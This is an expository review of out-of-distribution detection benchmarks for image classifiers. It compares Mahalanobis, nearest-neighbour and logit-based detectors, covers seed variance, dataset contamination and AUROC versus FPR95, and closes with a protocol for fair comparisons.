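In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) varied the network, the familiar data and the training method. They used two main networks: VGG-13, a convolutional network trained from scratch, and a pretrained vision transformer that they fine-tuned. The familiar data were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, CIFAR-100 regrouped into 20 broad classes, and TinyImageNet. They trained VGG-13 in three ways: with ordinary cross-entropy and an extra output that estimates confidence, with a method that mixes the network's predictions with the true labels, and with a method that allows the network to abstain. They trained each combination five times, with different random seeds.

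Half of the 22 detectors use class scores or probabilities, and half use activation vectors. The activation-based detectors include Mahalanobis distance with and without feature normalisation, ViM and Nearest Neighbor Guidance. The study omits plain k-th-neighbour distance, so its results cannot show whether that or Mahalanobis distance performs better. Tuning used only in-distribution data.

The OOD images came from six collections of scenes, textures and house numbers. Embeddings from a separate network, CLIP, were used to measure each collection's distance from the in-distribution data, and a clustering algorithm sorted the collections into near, mid and far. House numbers counted as mid for the CIFAR networks but far for the TinyImageNet networks.

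The main metric, AUGRC, averages the share of all inputs that the detector wrongly accepts as its threshold loosens. The test excluded familiar images that the network misclassified, so AUGRC ranks detectors in the same order as AUROC when the mix of familiar and OOD inputs is fixed.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier ranked the detectors within each test. To avoid counting tiny differences as wins, they applied a Friedman test, which checks whether average ranks differ by more than chance, and then used Conover's test to compare the detectors in pairs. Detectors that Conover's test could not distinguish from the top-ranked one, or from one another, formed a leading group. The table lists the detectors that appeared most often in these groups.

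| OOD inputs | VGG-13 | Fine-tuned vision transformer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Near | Energy score, highest logit | No consistent family |
| Mid | Cosine to class weights, distance to decision boundary, energy score | Reconstruction error from kernel principal components |
| Far | Cosine to class weights, distance to decision boundary, Nearest Neighbor Guidance | Residual length, ViM, a probability-based score called pNML |

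Normalisation improved Mahalanobis distance in 93% of comparisons on VGG-13 and 61% on the transformer, but even the normalised version rarely reached a leading group. In a supplementary test on ImageNet networks, the normalised version was the best detector in 34% of comparisons, more than any other detector, while the unnormalised version was best in 6%. The normalised version would therefore rank low in a benchmark of small images but high in a benchmark of ImageNet networks.

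### Choosing a detector from the network's geometry

Neural collapse accounts for part of this pattern. VGG-13's class means pointed in almost the same directions as its classifier weights, while the transformer's class means were only weakly aligned with its weights. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier found that scores based on class directions or decision boundaries did better on strongly collapsed networks, and scores based on reconstruction or residuals did better on weakly collapsed ones. They recommend measuring a network's geometry before choosing a detector.

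They then used eight measurements of collapse, all from training data, to predict which detectors would be competitive. They fitted the predictor on VGG-13 networks, applied it to ResNet-18 networks, and measured how far the best detector on each predicted shortlist fell behind the best of all 22. This shortfall was 55% to 80% smaller than the shortfall from always using the cosine to the class weights.

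That comparison overstates the procedure's benefit, because each shortlist contained about eight detectors and the calculation used only the best one, which an engineer could not identify without OOD data. It is fairer to compare the procedure with a random shortlist of the same length. The procedure's shortfall was about 36% smaller than the random shortlist's for near and mid OOD inputs and 65% smaller for far ones. On 47 ImageNet models and on fine-tuned transformers, random shortlists did about as well as predicted ones. The procedure is useful for convolutional networks similar to those it learned from, but there is little evidence that it is useful elsewhere.

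### Two earlier warnings

In *Is it all a cluster game?*, Sinhamahapatra, Koner and colleagues (2022) had already varied the training method, the clusters and the distance measure together. They trained a ResNet-50 with ordinary cross-entropy, with supervised contrastive learning, and with SimCLR, a contrastive method that uses no labels. They then grouped the activation vectors by class, by clustering algorithms, or into a single cluster, and measured cosine or Mahalanobis distance to the cluster centres.

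Sinhamahapatra and colleagues found that SimCLR worked best with one cluster and Mahalanobis distance. With one cluster per class, cosine similarity always beat Mahalanobis distance. Cross-entropy with cosine similarity beat both contrastive methods on CIFAR-100, but not on CIFAR-10. On a ResNet-18, SimCLR did better than the methods that use labels. They concluded that there was "no clear winner and not even a solid trend, yet".

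Szyc, Walkowiak and Maciejewski (2023) showed in *Why Out-of-Distribution Detection Experiments Are Not Reliable* that much smaller changes could change how detectors rank. They trained three public implementations of a ResNet with about 100 layers on CIFAR-10. The table gives AUROC in per cent with house numbers (SVHN) as the OOD set.

| Implementation | Classification accuracy | k-th neighbour | Mahalanobis | Local outlier factor, Euclidean | Local outlier factor, cosine | Energy score |
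| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 94.5 | 92.5 | 91.3 | 87.7 | 87.5 | 89.0 |
| Second | 93.6 | 93.6 | 90.1 | 91.8 | 91.4 | 79.9 |
| Third | 92.9 | 88.9 | 89.7 | 89.0 | 90.0 | 70.1 |

Accuracy changed by less than two points, but the energy score's AUROC fell by 19 points, and neighbour distance dropped from first to fourth among the seven detectors tested.

Changing only the random seed had an even larger effect. Across ten copies of a ResNet, the AUROC of neighbour distance on the same task had a standard deviation of 14.9 points and a range of 50. Depending on the seed, it was the best or the worst of the seven. By comparison, Szyc and colleagues list eight results from an earlier benchmark in which the winner led second place by at most 2.5 points.

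They attribute this to scarce reference data, since each class had about 5,000 images for some 2,000 features. Scarce data cannot be the whole explanation, because neighbour distance varied the most and does not estimate a covariance matrix. The pattern also reversed on text. Across eight copies of the language model BERT, results varied by 8 points for Mahalanobis distance and by 36 points for the highest class probability, so neither family of detectors was reliably more stable.

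Some rankings stayed the same across seeds. With CIFAR-100 as a near OOD set for the CIFAR-10 ResNet, the energy score ranked first, the highest logit second and the highest class probability third in all ten copies of the network. This agrees with the later finding that such scores perform best on near OOD inputs for convolutional networks.

Later work confirms the instability on larger models. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) tested 21 detectors on 56 versions of ResNet-50, all with the same architecture, and no detector was best for every training recipe. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026) found that replacing only the underlying vision-language model also changed the preferred detector. The claim of "not even a solid trend" is less well supported, because the controlled comparison of 22 detectors found trends with the severity of the shift and the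 degree of collapse.

Averaging a few runs may not be enough to rank methods reliably. *Addressing Randomness in Evaluation Protocols for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) ran 1,000 simulations for each method, then repeatedly drew five per method, the number typical studies used, to see which method would win. On one data set and metric, every method, including the simple baseline, had more than a 15% chance of coming first.

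### Training that compresses the classes

The same problem affects *Don't Collapse Your Features* (Ray, May 2026), which tested CenterLoss, a training penalty that pulls each activation vector towards its class centre. The detector used a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 and combined 128 features from the second of the network's four stages with 512 from the last. A small network then merged normalised Mahalanobis distance, cosine similarity to the class means and the classifier's uncertainty into one score.

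CenterLoss raised the ratio of between-class distance to within-class spread from 2.5 to 7.5 and slightly improved accuracy, but it lowered average AUROC over three kinds of OOD input from 94.8% to 93.7%. Ray suggests that tight classes leave less room for OOD inputs to stand out and make the covariance matrix unstable, but did not test either explanation separately.

The comparison used a single seed. Over five seeds, the version with CenterLoss ranged from 92.1% to 94.5%, so the 1.2-point difference is about half the variation from the seed alone. The one run without CenterLoss scored higher than all five runs with it, which is some evidence of a real effect but gives little indication of its size.

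By contrast, Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025), whose work Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier discuss, controlled the degree of collapse during training and found that stronger collapse helped detection. Contrastive training also makes classes more compact, and it greatly improved Sun and colleagues' neighbour detector. Compression may harm some scores and help others, but no one has yet shown that it harms detection in general.

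### Differences in how the detectors are set up

The choice of layer can look like a difference between distances. In Ray's tests with CenterLoss, using the last stage alone lowered AUROC on house numbers from 91.6% to 89.9% but left it unchanged on unfamiliar CIFAR-100 classes. A multi-layer Mahalanobis detector could therefore beat a single-layer neighbour detector on house numbers because of the extra layer. (This comparison also used one seed, so the size of the effect is uncertain.)

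Differences in normalisation also confound comparisons. Among Ray's baselines, neighbour distance averaged 89.7% and Mahalanobis distance 67.9%. But the neighbour detector used cosine distance, which ignores vector length, while the description of the Mahalanobis detector includes no normalisation. The 22-point gap may therefore come as much from vector length as from the choice between neighbours and class means.

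A shortage of reference examples probably explains the most puzzling result in Sinhamahapatra and colleagues' study. They gave each cluster its own covariance matrix, whose inverse is used to compute Mahalanobis distance. A standard ResNet-50 has 2,048 features and CIFAR-100 has only 500 training images per class, so a class's matrix has no true inverse. With SimCLR, Mahalanobis distance did best when all 50,000 images were in one cluster, which removes the shortage. Cosine similarity doesn't require a covariance matrix. The 2022 Wrocław simulations showed the same kind of failure.

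Tuning on OOD data gives an advantage that may not carry over to new kinds of input, as Lee and colleagues' original Mahalanobis detector showed. Ray trained the final scoring network on house numbers and random noise, which were also two of the three test types, although the test images were different. The baselines had no such training. Leaving out the house numbers did no measurable harm, but both versions of the network were trained on noise.

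### Differences in the OOD images

A benchmark's mix of near and far inputs can determine which detector ranks first. With CIFAR-100 and the fine-tuned transformer, eight detectors formed the leading group on far inputs when inputs were divided only into near and far. When Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier separated the mid inputs from the far ones, they found two results that pooling had hidden. Kernel reconstruction error led on the mid inputs, and residual length and ViM led on the remaining far ones.

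Many OOD collections also contain objects from the in-distribution classes. For *In or Out?* (2023), Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein inspected 400 random images from each of several collections used with ImageNet and counted those showing an object from one of ImageNet's thousand classes.

| OOD collection | Images showing an ImageNet class |
| --- | --- |
| Places | 59.5% |
| Species | 57.0% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
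| ImageNet-O | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

Some overlaps come from the labels, as with the hayfield category in Places and the hay class in ImageNet. Others are incidental, such as a striped texture image that shows a zebra.

If a detector accepted 95% of the contaminated Places images, as it does with in-distribution inputs, its FPR95 would be at least about 57% even if it rejected every genuine OOD image. Sun and colleagues' neighbour detector scored 59.2% on Places, which is close to that limit even though it looks poor.

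A detector can also get credit for mistakes. In Liu and colleagues' tests, a Mahalanobis detector accepted only 11.2% of the texture images. If a quarter of the texture images showed familiar objects, the detector must have rejected at least half of that quarter. The benchmark counted those rejections as correct, so a better network that recognised the objects would have scored worse.

Cleaning the collections can change the gap between detectors as well as their scores. On Places, removing the contaminated images lowered FPR95 by 19.6 points for a vision transformer's highest class probability and by 26.3 points for Mahalanobis distance. On Species, the reductions were 25.6 and 33.2 points.

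NINCO, the replacement by Bitterwolf and colleagues, has 5,879 hand-checked images in 64 classes, but averages over the whole dataset can still mislead. Their best detector overall, Mahalanobis distance on a pretrained vision transformer, accepted 98% of Galápagos fur seals and 84% of doughnuts as in-distribution. The network often confused the seals with sea lions, and it confused the doughnuts with bagels. Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend publishing the result for every class, along with the number of simple artificial images, such as plain black squares, that a detector fails to reject.

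### When AUROC and FPR95 disagree

For the third ResNet in the implementation table, the best detector differs between two metrics. The FPR95 values here come from Szyc and colleagues' supplement, which reports how many house numbers each detector rejected at the usual threshold.

| Detector | AUROC (higher is better) | FPR95 (lower is better) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mahalanobis | 89.7% | 61.1% |
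| Local outlier factor, Euclidean | 89.0% | 51.0% |

AUROC is the share of OOD inputs rejected, averaged over every possible false-alarm rate from 0% to 100%. FPR95 depends only on the share rejected at a false-alarm rate of 5%. At that rate, the local outlier factor rejects 49% of the house numbers and Mahalanobis distance rejects 39%. Mahalanobis distance has the higher AUROC because it rejects more of them at higher false-alarm rates, which few practical systems could tolerate. An engineer who can accept only 5% false alarms would do better with the local outlier factor here.

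### A protocol for a fair comparison

Papers that compare Mahalanobis distance with nearest neighbours often change three things at once. Standard Mahalanobis distance whitens the vectors without normalising their length and measures distance to class means, while Sun and colleagues' detector normalises length without whitening and measures distance to individual examples. Testing every combination of these choices separates their effects.

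| Activation vectors | Distance to nearest class mean | Distance to k-th neighbour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | Euclidean distance | Neighbour distance without normalisation |
| Normalised | Close to cosine distance | Sun and colleagues' detector |
| Whitened | Mahalanobis distance | Neighbour search with Mahalanobis distance |
| Normalised, then whitened | Mahalanobis++ | The same search on normalised vectors |

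The local outlier factor, shared-neighbour scores and reverse-neighbour scores can each form a further column. The procedure is then:

1. Train at least five copies of the network with different seeds. Save the activation vectors of all inputs once per copy, at the same layers, so that every measure works from identical numbers.
2. Divide the in-distribution data into a reference set, a tuning set and a test set. Compute class means and the whitening transformation from the reference set only, using a shared covariance with shrinkage.
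3. Tune without OOD data. Remove a tenth of the classes from the reference set, treat their tuning images as unfamiliar, and choose k and any other setting by how well the measure detects them. Repeat with different classes removed, and try the same number of settings for every measure. Then restore the full reference set. (The network has trained on the removed classes, so they are easier to detect than real OOD inputs. Retraining without them is stricter but costs more.)
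4. Test on hand-checked near, mid and far collections, and on simple artificial images. Keep the results separate.
5. Repeat with 10% and 1% of the reference set, re-estimating the covariance each time, to show which measures depend on plentiful data.
6. Report AUROC and FPR95 for each collection, with the range over copies. Compare measures within each copy before averaging, because a seed that hurts one measure may hurt the others too. Call differences smaller than the variation between copies ties.

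Five copies of the network, each trained from a different seed, are a minimum. If AUROC has a standard deviation of 0.85 points across seeds, as in Ray's study, the average of five copies has a standard error of about 0.4 points. If the standard deviation is 14.9 points, as Szyc and colleagues measured for neighbour distance, the standard error is 6.7 points, and reducing it to one point would take about 220 copies.
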